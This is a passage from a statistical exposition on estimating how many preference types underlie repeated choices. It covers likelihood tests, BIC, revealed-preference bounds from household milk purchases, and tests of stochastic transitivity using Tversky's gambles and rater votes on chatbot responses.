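U = (likelihood of B under the two-type model fitted to A) / (highest likelihood of B under any one-type model)

and rejects the one-type model if U is at least 20. The proof takes three steps. If one type is true, the likelihood of B under a model chosen without looking at B, divided by its likelihood under the true model, averages at most 1. The denominator of U is at least as large as the likelihood under the true model, so U also averages at most 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can't reach 20 more than one time in twenty. The argument holds for any sample size, even if the computer missed the best two-type fit,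 but it does require the highest one-type likelihood.

The guarantee reduces power. In the running example, where raters choose the longer answer with probability 0.8 or 0.2, the likelihood-ratio test with the 2.71 cut-off has an even chance of detecting the types with two votes each from about 20 raters. Universal inference needs at least 90 raters for the same chance, because only half of them contribute to U and the threshold is higher. Universal inference is most useful for complicated models where no other valid cut-off is available.

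### From one type to several

Rejecting one type shows only that there is more than one. Hao and Kasahara estimate the number by testing one type against two, then two against three, and so on until a test fails to reject. A third type could come from splitting either of the existing two, so their test tries each split and keeps the larger gain in fit. The reference distribution accounts for this choice. If every step uses a 5% level, the procedure will choose too many types about one time in twenty, however large the sample. That probability goes to zero only if the analyst gradually lowers the level as the sample grows.

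Hao and Kasahara applied the method to Japanese and Chilean manufacturers and found strong evidence of several types of production technology within narrowly defined industries. Firms differed in how much their output rises when they use more intermediate goods, such as materials. Economists usually allow some firms to be more productive than others but assume that all firms in an industry respond equally to extra inputs. For raters, the equivalent would be a difference in how strongly they respond to length. But the method doesn't apply directly to votes or career choices, because output is continuous and the test assumes that each type's random errors are normally distributed.

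Many analysts instead fit several numbers of types and choose the one with the lowest BIC:

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + (number of parameters) × log(number of people)

Under suitable conditions, the probability that BIC picks the correct number of types approaches 1 as the sample grows. Keribin proved this for a broad class of mixtures in 2000. The result requires the model of choices within each type to be correct. It doesn't set a false-alarm rate or guarantee good power in a particular sample. The usual derivation of BIC as an approximation to a Bayesian comparison also fails for mixtures, for the same reason that the chi-square limit does.

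With 100 raters and two votes each, BIC selects two types over one only if the doubled gain exceeds 9.2. In the running example, it would do so about 70% of the time, compared with 98% for the test with the 2.71 cut-off, but its false-alarm rate is about 0.1% instead of 5%. The penalty in AIC, a similar criterion, is 2 per parameter at any sample size, so the probability of selecting too many types doesn't vanish in large samples. In Hao and Kasahara's simulations, sequential testing selected the correct number more often than either criterion.

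None of these methods can find the correct number of types if people don't fall into types. When preferences vary smoothly, BIC tends to select more types as the sample grows, because each added type improves the approximation. Even if men don't fall into four distinct groups, the four types in the career model may usefully summarize continuous differences in talent and taste.

### A lower bound from the rank of a table

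A simpler method gives a minimum number of types without requiring a model of choices within each type. The analyst divides each person's choices into two blocks and makes a table of how often each outcome in one block occurs with each outcome in the other. In the running example, each block is a single vote:

| | Longer on pair two | Shorter on pair two |
|---|---|---|
| Longer on pair one | 0.34 | 0.16 |
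| Shorter on pair one | 0.16 | 0.34 |

If choices are independent given a person's type, each entry in a type's table is a product of probabilities. For the long-preferring type, the entries are 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. The rows of each type's table are all multiples of a single row, so the table has rank 1. With M types, the population table is a weighted sum of M such tables, so its rank is at most M. Its rank is therefore a lower bound on the number of types.

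A two-by-two table has rank 1 only if its determinant is zero. Here the determinant is 0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.09, which equals the variance between types. Because it isn't zero, there must be more than one type. With real data, the analyst has to check that the determinant differs from zero by more than chance would explain. For a two-by-two table, this is the ordinary chi-square test of independence. With 100 raters, the test statistic would be about 13, far above the cut-off of 3.84.

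Hao and Kasahara note that Kasahara and Shimotsu developed a way to estimate this lower bound in 2014. The method doesn't specify how choices depend on skills or wages. It does use choice probabilities, unlike methods that find the smallest number of preference orderings that can explain a set of purchases.

The bound can be too low. A two-by-two table has rank at most 2, so it can't reveal a third type. Suppose the raters are split equally among types that choose the longer answer with probability 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. With two votes per block, the count of long answers in a block is 0, 1 or 2, and the resulting three-by-three table has rank 3 but is very close to a table of rank 2. Distinguishing the two would take roughly 7,000 raters with four votes each, whereas 50 raters with two votes each give about 80% power to rule out a single type in the original example.

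### How many choices each person must make

Even the exact population table doesn't identify the two types in the running example. Suppose instead that 4 raters in 13 choose the longer answer with probability 0.95 and the other 9 with probability 0.3. The average is still 0.5 and the variance between types is still 0.09, so two votes per rater give exactly the same table, which can show that raters differ but not how they differ.

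A third vote distinguishes the two cases. The probability of three long answers is 26% with the original types and 28% with the alternative ones. In general, m votes per rater give m independent frequencies, because the probabilities of the m + 1 possible counts add up to 1. A model with M types has M choice probabilities and M − 1 free shares, or 2M − 1 unknowns. Each rater must therefore cast at least 2M − 1 votes, which means three for two types and seven for four. Estimating the frequencies precisely takes many raters, but adding raters can't make up for too few votes from each.

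The same arithmetic limits how much a mixture can reveal about smooth variation. With ten votes per rater, six types can exactly reproduce the distribution of counts from any population, including one in which every rater has a slightly different taste. Evidence for six types in such data would therefore be equally consistent with continuous variation in taste.

Four types would need seven years of data under this rule, and Wolpin and Keane have 11. Choices among five activities also contain more information than votes between two answers, and wages add more. But the rule assumes that a person's choice probabilities are the same each time, and in a career they change with age, schooling and experience.

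### Habit and experience can look like types

Tests for types in repeated choices all assume some version of the claim that a person's choices are independent given their type. Economists use the term "state dependence" for cases where an earlier choice itself changes the probability of a later one. For example, a man who works as an electrician for a year gets better at the job, so he is more likely to do it the following year, even if he began with the same talents as everyone else.

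State dependence can reproduce the running example exactly. Suppose all raters are alike. Each answers the first question at random and then repeats the previous choice with probability 0.68, perhaps to seem consistent. Both choices are long with probability 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34, and the table is the same as with two types. The determinant is again 0.09, so the rank test would reject a single type even though there is only one.

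Longer sequences can separate the two explanations. The table gives the probability that two votes by the same rater match.

| Distance between votes | Two types | Identical raters with a habit |
|---|---|---|
| Consecutive | 68% | 68% |
| Two apart | 68% | 56% |
| Three apart | 68% | 52% |

The order of the votes also helps distinguish types from a habit. With types alone, long–long–short and long–short–long each have a probability of 8%. With the habit, the probabilities are 10.9% and 5.1%, because long–short–long requires two switches. An analyst who knows the order can therefore compare how often sequences with the same number of long answers occur. If the items were in random order and only types link the votes, these sequences should be equally common, however many types there are. Comparing votes that are far apart also removes most of the effect of a short-lived habit.

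The effects of earlier career choices can last for decades, so waiting doesn't remove them. In Wolpin and Keane's model, schooling and experience change later wages, and types capture the lasting differences that remain. Separating the two depends on how the model describes the effects of experience and on its assumption that random shocks are unrelated from year to year. If an injury keeps a man at home for three years, the model may attribute some of that time at home to his type, which would overstate how much differences at 16 matter.

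By 16, some of the men had completed more years of school than others, and this difference may have depended on lasting differences in ability or taste. The 1997 model therefore lets the share of men in each type depend on schooling at 16. Without that adjustment, the estimated effect of an extra year at school could include the effect of lasting talent.

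## Household shopping: the smallest number of preference types that fits the choices

Counting types in the career data required a formula for the random part of each man's choices. Economists who study shopping have a method that needs no such formula. It assumes that choices have no random part and that every household buys the basket it likes best among those it can afford. If two households' purchases could not both come from the same preferences, the households must have different preferences.

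Suppose two households buy whole and skimmed milk at different prices per litre.

| Household | Price, whole | Price, skimmed | Litres, whole | Litres, skimmed | Cost | Cost of the other's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 8 |

Household A spent 10 and could have bought B's basket for 8 and spent the other 2 on more milk. If more milk is always better, A must prefer its own basket to B's. By the same argument, B prefers its own basket to A's. A utility function gives each basket a number, higher for better baskets, so no single function can rank each of these baskets above the other.

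### Forbidden cycles and Afriat's theorem

With more households, a conflict can run through a chain of purchases. Write pᵢ·q for the cost of basket q at household i's prices. Household i's purchase qᵢ reveals a preference over another basket qⱼ if

pᵢ·qᵢ ≥ pᵢ·qⱼ

and the preference is strict if qⱼ would have cost less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids any cycle of these preferences that includes a strict one, such as A's basket over B's, B's over C's, and C's over A's. Afriat's theorem, which dates from 1967, is that one utility function fits a set of purchases if and only if they pass this test. The function must increase with the quantity of each good, but otherwise the analyst doesn't have to choose its form.

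The proof turns the problem into a search for two numbers per household, a utility level U and a positive value λ for an extra unit of money. For every two households, they must satisfy

Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ(pᵢ·qⱼ − pᵢ·qᵢ)

In the milk example, this requires U(B) ≤ U(A) − 2λ(A) and U(A) ≤ U(B) − 2λ(B). Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2λ(A) − 2λ(B), which is impossible when both λs are positive. Afriat showed that suitable numbers always exist when there is no forbidden cycle. The smallest value of Uᵢ + λᵢ(pᵢ·q − pᵢ·qᵢ) across households then defines a utility function over baskets q that fits all the purchases.

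If A and B had bought each other's baskets, each would have spent 8 when the other's basket cost 10. Neither purchase would reveal a preference between the two baskets, so one utility function would fit both.

### The minimum number of types in Danish milk purchases

When pooled purchases fail the test, the analyst can divide the households into groups that each pass on their own. The minimum number of types is the smallest number of groups that allows this. It is 1 if one utility function fits everyone's purchases, and it equals the number of households if every pair of households conflicts.

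Crawford and Pendakur (2013), in *How many types are there?*, applied this idea to 500 Danish households that bought six kinds of milk. The data cover each household's purchases over one month and the prices it paid, so each household contributes a single basket. There are too many ways to divide 500 households into groups for a computer to try them all, so Crawford and Pendakur calculated bounds on the smallest number of types.

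Any division in which every group passes gives an upper bound on the number of types needed. A computer can find such a division by taking the households in random order, putting each into the first group that still passes with it, and starting a new group when none does. A set of households in which every two conflict gives a lower bound, since each needs its own type. Crawford and Pendakur concluded that four or five types are enough to account for all 500 baskets.

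The method can find different preference types from one anonymous choice per person, which seems to contradict the earlier result that such data are uninformative. It can do this partly because prices differ, which lets the analyst compare baskets from different budgets, but mainly because it assumes that nobody chooses at random. Under that assumption, if half of a group of raters voted for a long answer and half for a short one, the method would find two types, even if they had all flipped coins.

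### Conflicts as a graph

Cosaert (2019), in *What Types are There?*, simplified the calculation by considering only conflicts between two people. Each person is a dot in a graph, and a line joins any two people whose choices conflict. Each dot has a colour, which represents a type, and dots joined by a line must have different colours. Cosaert proved that the smallest number of colours that works, called the graph's chromatic number, equals the smallest number of types that separates all the conflicting pairs.

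With two goods, a set of purchases without conflicting pairs has no longer cycles either, so the chromatic number is the minimum number of types. With three or more goods, as in the milk data, three households can form a cycle even if any two of them are compatible, so the chromatic number is only a lower bound on the number of types.

Even without longer cycles, a group can need several types although any given pair of members is unlikely to conflict. A group of 15 people contains 105 pairs, and if each pair has an independent 1% chance of conflict, the chance that no pair conflicts is only 35%.

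Having more choices per person can also raise the number of types, because real differences have more chances to appear and people have more chances to make mistakes. A higher number of types therefore isn't by itself evidence that tastes differ more.

### Prices that hide real types

The test can find a conflict only where budgets cross, meaning that each household could have afforded something the other couldn't. If all households pay the same prices, a single preference type always fits the purchases. A household that spends more could have afforded the baskets of those that spent less, but they couldn't have afforded its basket, and equal spending reveals no strict preference. Even if one household bought only whole milk and its neighbour only skimmed milk, the minimum would still be one type.

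The number of types therefore depends on the budgets as well as on people's tastes. Cherchye, Saelens and Tuncer, in *From unobserved to observed preference heterogeneity*, ran an online experiment in which 148 people divided a budget between holiday and shopping vouchers, and a few minutes between typing names for money and watching funny cat videos. The voucher choices required at least 19 types and the time choices at least 21, several times as many as the milk purchases of 500 households required. Cherchye and colleagues suggest that the time choices required more types partly because their budget lines crossed more often.

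The definition of a conflict probably also raised the number of types. It was stricter than GARP and treated any two people with the same budget who chose different baskets as conflicting, even if both would have been equally happy with either basket. The voucher task had nine budgets, so about 16 people shared each one. If all 16 chose different baskets, the analyst would need 16 types before comparing choices across budgets.

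A useful check, based on an idea Bronars proposed in 1987, is to simulate shoppers who spend the same budgets at random. If the random shoppers' choices rarely conflict, a low number of types is weak evidence that real shoppers agree. If the random shoppers need about as many types as the real ones, the data provide no evidence that the real shoppers share a few sets of preferences.

A minimum number of types has no p-value, but an analyst can test whether a recorded trait is related to preference type. Cherchye and colleagues split their participants by marital status and found the minimum for each group. For the voucher task, these minimums added up to 21, only slightly more than the 19 types needed for everyone together, which suggested that single people and couples had different preferences. But when they assigned marital status at random 200 times, 16% of the shuffles gave a total below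 21, so the apparent link with marital status could easily be chance.

### Mistakes that create false types

A shopper who buys the wrong carton by mistake can end up with choices that conflict with everyone else's and so need a separate type. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, reanalysed the Danish results to see how much each type contributed. The table is derived from the figures and cut-offs in that analysis.

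| Types allowed | Households that fit no type | Extra households explained by the last type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | 321 |
| 2 | 79 | 100 |
| 3 | 26 | 53 |
| 4 | 8 | 18 |
| 5 | 0 | 8 |

These figures are approximate, because Crawford and Pendakur's algorithm may have missed slightly better ways to divide the households. Even so, one type accounts for 64% of the households and the fifth for only eight of them. Those eight seem more likely to reflect a few odd shopping trips than a distinct set of tastes.

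The oldest remedy is to leave some choices out. *Determining All Maximal Data Subsets Consistent with Revealed Preference* (Houtman and Maks, 1985) gives an algorithm for finding the largest sets of choices that a single set of preferences can explain. An analyst can treat the rest as mistakes. In the milk data, this would mean that more than a third of the households had made a mistake, which is no more believable than the fifth type.

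Liang's method is a compromise between the two. It chooses the number of types k that minimises

k + λε(k)

where ε(k) is the number of choices that k types leave unexplained. (This λ is a weight the analyst sets, unrelated to the λs in Afriat's theorem.) A further type is worth adding only if it explains at least 1/λ more choices. Liang recommends setting 1/λ slightly above the number of mistakes the analyst expects. With 500 households and a 5% error rate, a type must explain at least 25 extra households, so the answer is three types. At 2% it is four, at 15% it is two, and above 20% it is one.

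Liang proves that this procedure finds the correct number of types with enough data, provided that mistakes are rare and the types differ on enough of the choices. The more types there are, the rarer mistakes must be. With six types, the guarantee holds only if fewer than about one in ten choices are mistakes. But the error rate can't be estimated from the data if each household buys only once, and any number of types from one to five is defensible for some error rate. Repeated purchases by the same household would help, just as asking raters the same question twice does. The procedure also treats any real type with too few members as error.

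Another remedy keeps every household but ignores small conflicts. Afriat's efficiency index multiplies each household's spending by a number e between 0 and 1 before comparing baskets:

e × pᵢ·qᵢ ≥ pᵢ·qⱼ

Households A and B each spent 10 and could have bought the other's basket for 8. Their conflict disappears when e falls to 0.8, so an analyst who allows households to waste a fifth of their budget would put them in the same type. Cherchye and colleagues mentioned this option but instead repeated their main comparisons on 200 random subsamples, each with 80% of the participants, to check that the results didn't depend on a few unusual people.

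Surana (2025), in *How different are we?*, objects that efficiency indices measure conflicts in monetary terms and tend to understate differences in preference. Two households with similar prices and incomes can look alike on such an index even if they rank baskets very differently.

### The fewest rankings that fit raters' votes

The same idea works for votes on chatbot responses and is simpler without prices. Each vote for a over b is a strict preference. A set of votes fits a single ranking if and only if it contains no cycle, so the task is to find the fewest rankings such that each rater's votes all fit one of them.

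Suppose four raters each judge two pairs drawn from four responses to the same prompt.

| Rater | First vote | Second vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a over b | c over d |
| 2 | b over c | a over d |
| 3 | c over a | b over d |
| 4 | d over a | d over b |

Rater 4 conflicts with rater 2 about a and d, and with rater 3 about b and d. No other two raters conflict, so the graph has two lines and its chromatic number is 2. One valid colouring puts raters 1, 2 and 3 together and rater 4 alone. But between them, those three raters prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, which no single ranking allows. The only workable division into two groups puts raters 1 and 4 together, with the ranking c, d, a, b, and raters 2 and 3 together, with the ranking b, c, a, d.

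Although this division is unique, it doesn't show that raters 1 and 4 have similar tastes. Surana measures the distance between two people by the number of pairs they rank in opposite orders, and uses their choices to find the smallest and largest possible distances. Raters 1 and 4 could both have the ranking c, d, a, b, which gives a distance of 0. But rater 1's two votes also fit a, b, c, d, and rater 4's two votes also fit d, c, b, a. Those rankings disagree on all six pairs of responses, which gives a distance of 6. Finding the minimum number of types means assuming that raters agree wherever their votes allow it.

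Rater codes also affect the minimum number of types. Suppose three raters' full rankings, from best to worst, are abc, acb and cba. If the votes are anonymous, the first and last rankings can explain all of them, so the minimum is two types. With rater codes, the minimum is three, because the second rater prefers both a and c to b, and neither of the other rankings does. Liang proves that when the data don't show which choices came from the same preferences, no set of three or more rankings can be recovered uniquely, even if nobody makes mistakes.

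Many preference datasets contain too few overlapping votes for the method to work. In HH-RLHF, a prompt typically has two responses and one vote, so there can be no cycle and one ranking per prompt fits every vote. To compare votes across prompts, an analyst would have to sort responses into kinds, such as long and cautious or short and direct, and look for cycles among the kinds. A cycle could then arise because one of the long responses was wrong, even if all the raters had the same tastes.

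Voting errors are also a bigger problem than shopping errors in one respect, because a rater with several votes can contradict themselves, while a household that appears only once in the data can't. If a rater prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, no ranking fits all three votes. Adding more rankings won't help, so the analyst has to drop or excuse at least one vote. These contradictions would be common in the running example, where raters choose their preferred length only 80% of the time. For raters this unreliable, it makes more sense to test choice probabilities, using stochastic versions of transitivity, than to require every vote to fit a ranking.

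## Choices between gambles: cycles and stochastic transitivity

People who choose repeatedly between the same two gambles often pick each some of the time, so a single contradiction in their choices is weak evidence of intransitive preferences. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, therefore tested choice probabilities, using five gambles that each paid a prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
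|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The card for each gamble gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. The discs for neighbouring gambles, such as a and b, look almost the same, so a person may ignore the difference and choose the larger prize. The discs for a and e clearly differ, so the same person may choose e for its better chance. Someone who follows this rule prefers a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e to a.

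Tversky gave 18 Harvard undergraduates a preliminary test. He invited back the eight who usually took the larger prize on at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and usually chose e over a. If all 18 had chosen at random, about three would have passed. Over five weekly sessions, each of the eight chose 20 times between the gambles in each pair, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices hard to remember.

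### Weak stochastic transitivity

Write P(a,b) for the probability of choosing a over b. Weak stochastic transitivity is the condition that

if P(a,b) ≥ ½ and P(b,c) ≥ ½, then P(a,c) ≥ ½

for every three options. The Bradley–Terry model demands much more. Its scores are additive, so the log-odds of a over c must equal the log-odds of a over b plus the log-odds of b over c.

Six of the eight participants broke the weak condition. Participant 1, for example, took the larger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Tversky tested each person by setting the probabilities that broke the condition to one half and doubling the resulting loss in log-likelihood. Five of the six results were significant at the 5% level.

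However, the condition allows any ranking of the gambles, so the test should use whichever ranking fits the person's choices best. The last two columns below show the results of applying this rule to the published choice shares.

| Participant | Tversky's statistic | Tversky's p-value | Best-fitting ranking | Statistic for that ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8 | < 0.01 | b, c, d, e, a | 9.3 |
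| 2 | 7.8 | < 0.05 | b, c, d, e, a | 4.5 |
| 3 | 6.0 | < 0.05 | a, b, c, d, e | 6.0 |
| 4 | 15.9 | < 0.01 | c, d, e, a, b | 2.6 |
| 5 | 5.2 | < 0.10 | d, a, e, b, c | 3.9 |
| 6 | 7.4 | < 0.01 | e, a, b, c, d | 7.3 |

The strongest result, for participant 4, almost disappears. The ranking c, d, e, a, b contradicts only two of this person's majorities, 65% for b over c and 60% for e over c, and majorities of that size can easily occur by chance in 20 choices.

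Iverson and Falmagne (1985) used an order-constrained likelihood-ratio test that allows each person a different ranking. They concluded that Tversky's data did not require rejecting transitivity for any participant. The test's reference distribution is a mixture of chi-squares, as it was for a variance of zero, because when a pair's true choice probability is exactly one half, the observed proportion falls on the wrong side of one half in half of all samples. If each gamble always beats the next one in a person's true ranking and the other six pairs are even, the 5% cut-off is about 8.4. Only participant 1's statistic exceeds it, with a p-value of about 0.03. Among eight transitive people, the chance of at least one p-value that low is about 24%.

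The statistical case for cycles is therefore much weaker than it first looked, but Tversky had other evidence. All the violations ran in the direction he had predicted, which the test does not take into account. Participant 4 also described the rule in an interview, saying he chose the larger prize when the gambles were close and the better chance of winning when they were far apart. Tversky then gave the preliminary test to 36 new students, and 13 passed, compared with the five or six expected from random choice. When he doubled the differences in the chance of winning to make them easier to see, only six passed. But passing doesn't require a cycle, since a person with the ranking b, c, d, e, a would also pass.

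### Majority cycles from transitive people

Suppose raters fall into three equally large groups and always vote according to their own ranking. From best to worst, the first group ranks three responses a, b, c, the second ranks them b, c, a, and the third ranks them c, a, b. Two thirds of raters then prefer a to b (the first and third groups), two thirds prefer b to c (the first and second), and two thirds prefer c to a (the second and third). This is a majority cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. It violates weak stochastic transitivity even though each rater's own preferences are transitive.

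One person can produce the same pattern if their ranking changes from day to day. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a student who meets his adviser three times a week and lets her choose between two meeting places each time. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each in 20 of 30 cases. Her preferences seem circular because she teaches in a different building each day and always picks the nearer place.

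Another adviser in the example chooses the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. There is no cycle here, yet no mixture of rankings can produce these figures. The first preference fails at most 10% of the time and so does the second, so both must hold at least 80% of the time. Whenever both hold, a transitive person also prefers the alumni centre to the coffee shop, so that figure can't be below 80%. The general rule is the triangle inequality:

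P(a,b) + P(b,c) − P(a,c) ≤ 1

The table compares what the three conditions require of P(a,c) when the other two probabilities are equal.

| P(a,b) and P(b,c) | Bradley–Terry | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% each | exactly 69% | at least 50% | at least 20% |
| 67% each | exactly 80% | at least 50% | at least 33% |
| 90% each | exactly 99% | at least 50% | at least 80% |

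A mixture of rankings can produce a cycle that satisfies the triangle inequality, but it can't produce win rates that violate the inequality. *Is Complexity the Problem?* shows that a violation also rules out a mixture of raters who each follow their own set of scores but make random errors. If there are at most five options and the inequality holds for every three of them in every order, some mixture of rankings reproduces all the win rates. With more than five options, the win rates must also meet further conditions.

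With pooled votes, the argument also holds only if the same mix of raters judges every pair. Suppose programmers all rank three responses a, b, c and beginners all rank them c, b, a. If programmers judge a against b and b against c, and beginners judge a against c, the left-hand side is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, the largest violation possible, even though every rater is transitive. Assigning items to raters at random prevents this.

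### The evidence for intransitive individuals

Regenwetter and colleagues reanalyzed Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They found violations of the triangle inequality only about as often as would be expected from a 5% false-alarm rate. They also ran a new experiment with gambles and again concluded that preferences were transitive.

With 20 choices per pair, though, one person's result is weak evidence. Participant 1's choices among a, c and e give 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, which is above the limit of 1, but the standard error is 0.17. A test of this inequality alone would have 80% power only if the true value were about 1.4. The case for transitivity depends on how many people and studies show the same result.

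Real cycles may still occur with options designed to produce them. For example, three lotteries could each pay one of three equally likely prizes: $2, $4 or $9 in the first, $1, $6 or $8 in the second, and $3, $5 or $7 in the third. All three pay $5 on average. But the first has a five in nine chance of paying more than the second, the second has the same chance of beating the third, and so does the third of beating the first. Anyone who picks the lottery more likely to pay more from each pair will choose in a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built lotteries on this principle and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of choice, even after they considered explanations based on random but transitive choice.

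If a triangle violation in preference data persists under random assignment, transitive raters with different tastes can't have caused it. The analyst then has to look for another cause, such as raters who judge different pairs by different criteria.

### Why the absence of a cycle doesn't show agreement

Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses a, b, c and the other 40% rank them c, b, a. The two types disagree about every pair, but a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, each with 60% of the votes, so there is no cycle and weak stochastic transitivity holds. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit these votes, because the first two results imply that a should beat c with 69%. If the types were equally large, this misfit would disappear too, as it did for raters with opposite tastes in length.

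Cycles also matter to AI developers because a reward model's scores always imply a ranking, and no ranking can agree with all the majorities in a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can rank every pair of responses as the majority does if and only if there is no cycle. It also proves that, with at least three raters, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows.

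That second result assumes that raters draw their rankings independently and that every possible ranking has a nonzero probability. With three raters, three responses and all rankings equally likely, a cycle appears in only one case in 18. Real raters also agree that some responses are useless, which makes cycles less likely.

### Counting circular triads

The oldest test in this family measures how consistent a single rater is. In 1940, Kendall and Babington Smith proposed having a rater judge every pair once and counting the circular triads, which are sets of three options where the rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Five options contain ten triads, of which a rater who votes at random makes 2.5 circular on average and a rater who follows a ranking makes none.

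The null hypothesis here is that the rater votes at random, so a low count of circular triads is evidence of real preferences. The test needs at least six options to reach significance at the 5% level. With five options, random votes contain no circular triads 11.7% of the time, so even a perfectly consistent rater can't produce a significant result. With six options, the figure is 2.2%.

Analysts also count circular triads among pooled majorities, but the count is a poor measure of how far the data are from a ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues take 102 options in a perfect ranking and reverse the preference between two of them. If the two options are two places apart, the reversal creates one circular triad. If they are at opposite ends of the ranking, it creates 100.

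### Splitting preferences into scores and cycles

A more powerful approach uses the size of each preference as well as its direction. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) developed such an approach for comparisons with a numerical margin, such as points in a game. Any set of average margins splits into a part explained by differences between scores and a cyclic part. Suppose a beats b by 5 points, b beats c by 4, and a beats c by 3. The best-fitting scores are 5, 2 and 0, which predict margins of 3, 2 and 5. Subtracting these from the actual margins leaves the cyclic part, which is 2 points for a over b, 2 for b over c, and 2 for c over a.

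The test statistic is

R = sum over pairs of n × (average margin − difference in fitted scores)²

where n is the number of comparisons of the pair. With ten comparisons per pair, R is 120 in this example. If the scores are additive and the errors are normally distributed, R divided by the error variance follows a chi-square distribution, with degrees of freedom counted as for the Vienna table.

The test can reject additive scores even without a majority cycle. In the example, a still beats both others because the score part is larger than the cyclic part.

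Using every margin greatly increases power. Singh and Davidov simulated 30 options with ten comparisons per pair and a cyclic part that involved only four options. A count of circular triads among the majorities detected the cyclic part in 7.8% of samples, a version of the count that used margins detected it in 49.6%, and R detected it in 81.8%.

R has no power when the comparisons form a tree, meaning that they connect the options without a closed loop. If raters compare a with b, b with c, and c with d, but no other pairs, some set of scores fits every average margin exactly, so R is always zero. The two replies to a prompt in HH-RLHF form the smallest such tree. Adding more votes on the same pairs doesn't help, but adding a single comparison that closes a loop allows R to differ from zero.

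The same test rejected additive scores in each of nine seasons of American professional basketball, with p-values below 0.001 in eight of them. But the teams in cycles changed from season to season. A team in a cycle one season had a 51% chance of being in one the next, compared with 39% for other teams. An analyst who finds a cycle among chatbot responses should check whether the same responses form a cycle in new votes before attributing it to lasting differences between raters.

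For votes without margins, Singh and Davidov sketch a version that replaces average margins with win rates and score differences with Bradley–Terry predictions. It resembles Pearson's chi-square without the division by p(1 − p). They consider it not fully satisfactory, because it doesn't account for the votes being binary. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, designed a test specifically for such votes. By their measure of distance, the smallest departure from the model that any test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk), for n options and k votes on every pair. A test can therefore work with only a few votes per pair if there are many options. As with the score test, a rejection doesn't show why the model fails.

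### Testing for transitivity instead of against it

A test may fail to reject transitivity only because it has too little data. In *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, Toyoda (2026) makes a violation of transitivity the null hypothesis, so rejecting it is evidence that transitivity holds. For every set of three options, the test measures how much the log-likelihood would fall if the probabilities had to form a cycle in either direction. The statistic is twice the smallest fall, and the 5% cut-off is 4.23. The cut-off is the same for any number of options, because the test rejects the null only if every set of three exceeds it.

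Suppose that among three options, a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, each with exactly 60% of the votes. The test then needs 106 votes on each pair to confirm transitivity. With 55% majorities, it needs 423 votes on each pair.

The data from Tversky's participant 8 show how much the choice of null hypothesis matters. This person's majorities all fit the ranking a, b, c, e, d, so the usual test gives a statistic of zero, which is no evidence against transitivity. But c and e each beat d only 60% of the time, and if c had narrowly lost to d instead, there would be a cycle. Toyoda's statistic is 0.8, far below the cut-off, so 20 choices per pair can't establish that this person is transitive either.

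The test assumes that all votes are independent and that every pair has the same number of votes. A developer who confirmed that pooled votes are transitive would know that a single ranking can match the majority vote on every pair, but not whether raters agree, as the 60–40 example shows.

### Seventeen snacks and a shared direction of preference

The test of shared tastes mentioned earlier, from *Is Complexity the Problem?*, uses data from an experiment that John Clithero published in 2018. In the experiment, 31 people made two sets of choices between snacks. In one set, each person chose once from each of the 136 possible pairs of 17 snacks.

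The pooled choices include cycles. M&M's beat Fruit Snacks, Fruit Snacks beat Reese's, and Reese's beat M&M's, each by 18 votes to 13. Of the 680 possible sets of three snacks, 4% broke weak stochastic transitivity, and 42% broke a stronger condition that any single set of scores implies. Under that condition, if P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both at least one half, P(a,c) must be at least as large as each of them. None broke the triangle inequality, although about a third of randomly generated win rates would. Different rankings are therefore enough to explain the cycles, but the pooled figures can't prove that people's rankings differed.

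In the other set of choices, each person said whether they preferred each of the 17 snacks to a 3 Musketeers bar, and answered every question ten times. The null hypothesis is that all 31 people tend to choose the same option on each question, though the strength of that tendency can differ from person to person.

To calculate the statistic, the analyst tries each possible shared direction for each question. For each direction, the analyst assigns a probability of one half to anyone whose answers lean the other way and doubles the resulting loss in log-likelihood. A person who goes against the shared direction ten times out of ten adds 13.9. The analyst keeps the direction with the smallest total for each question and adds up the 17 totals. The exact reference distribution is a complicated mixture, so the study uses a cautious substitute, a chi-square with 31 × 17 = 527 degrees of freedom,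 whose 5% cut-off is about 582.

The reported statistic is 3,363 (p < 0.001). That figure looks too high, because the largest possible value is 3,535 and would require an almost even split on every question, when some of the snacks were clearly more popular than others. The conclusion doesn't depend on it, however. The study also gives the answers to two of the questions:

| Fruit Snacks over 3 Musketeers | M&M's over 3 Musketeers | People |
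|---|---|---|
| Always yes | Always no | 9 |
| Always no | Always yes | 6 |
| Always yes | Always yes | 7 |
| Always no | Always no | 4 |
| Any other pattern | | 5 |

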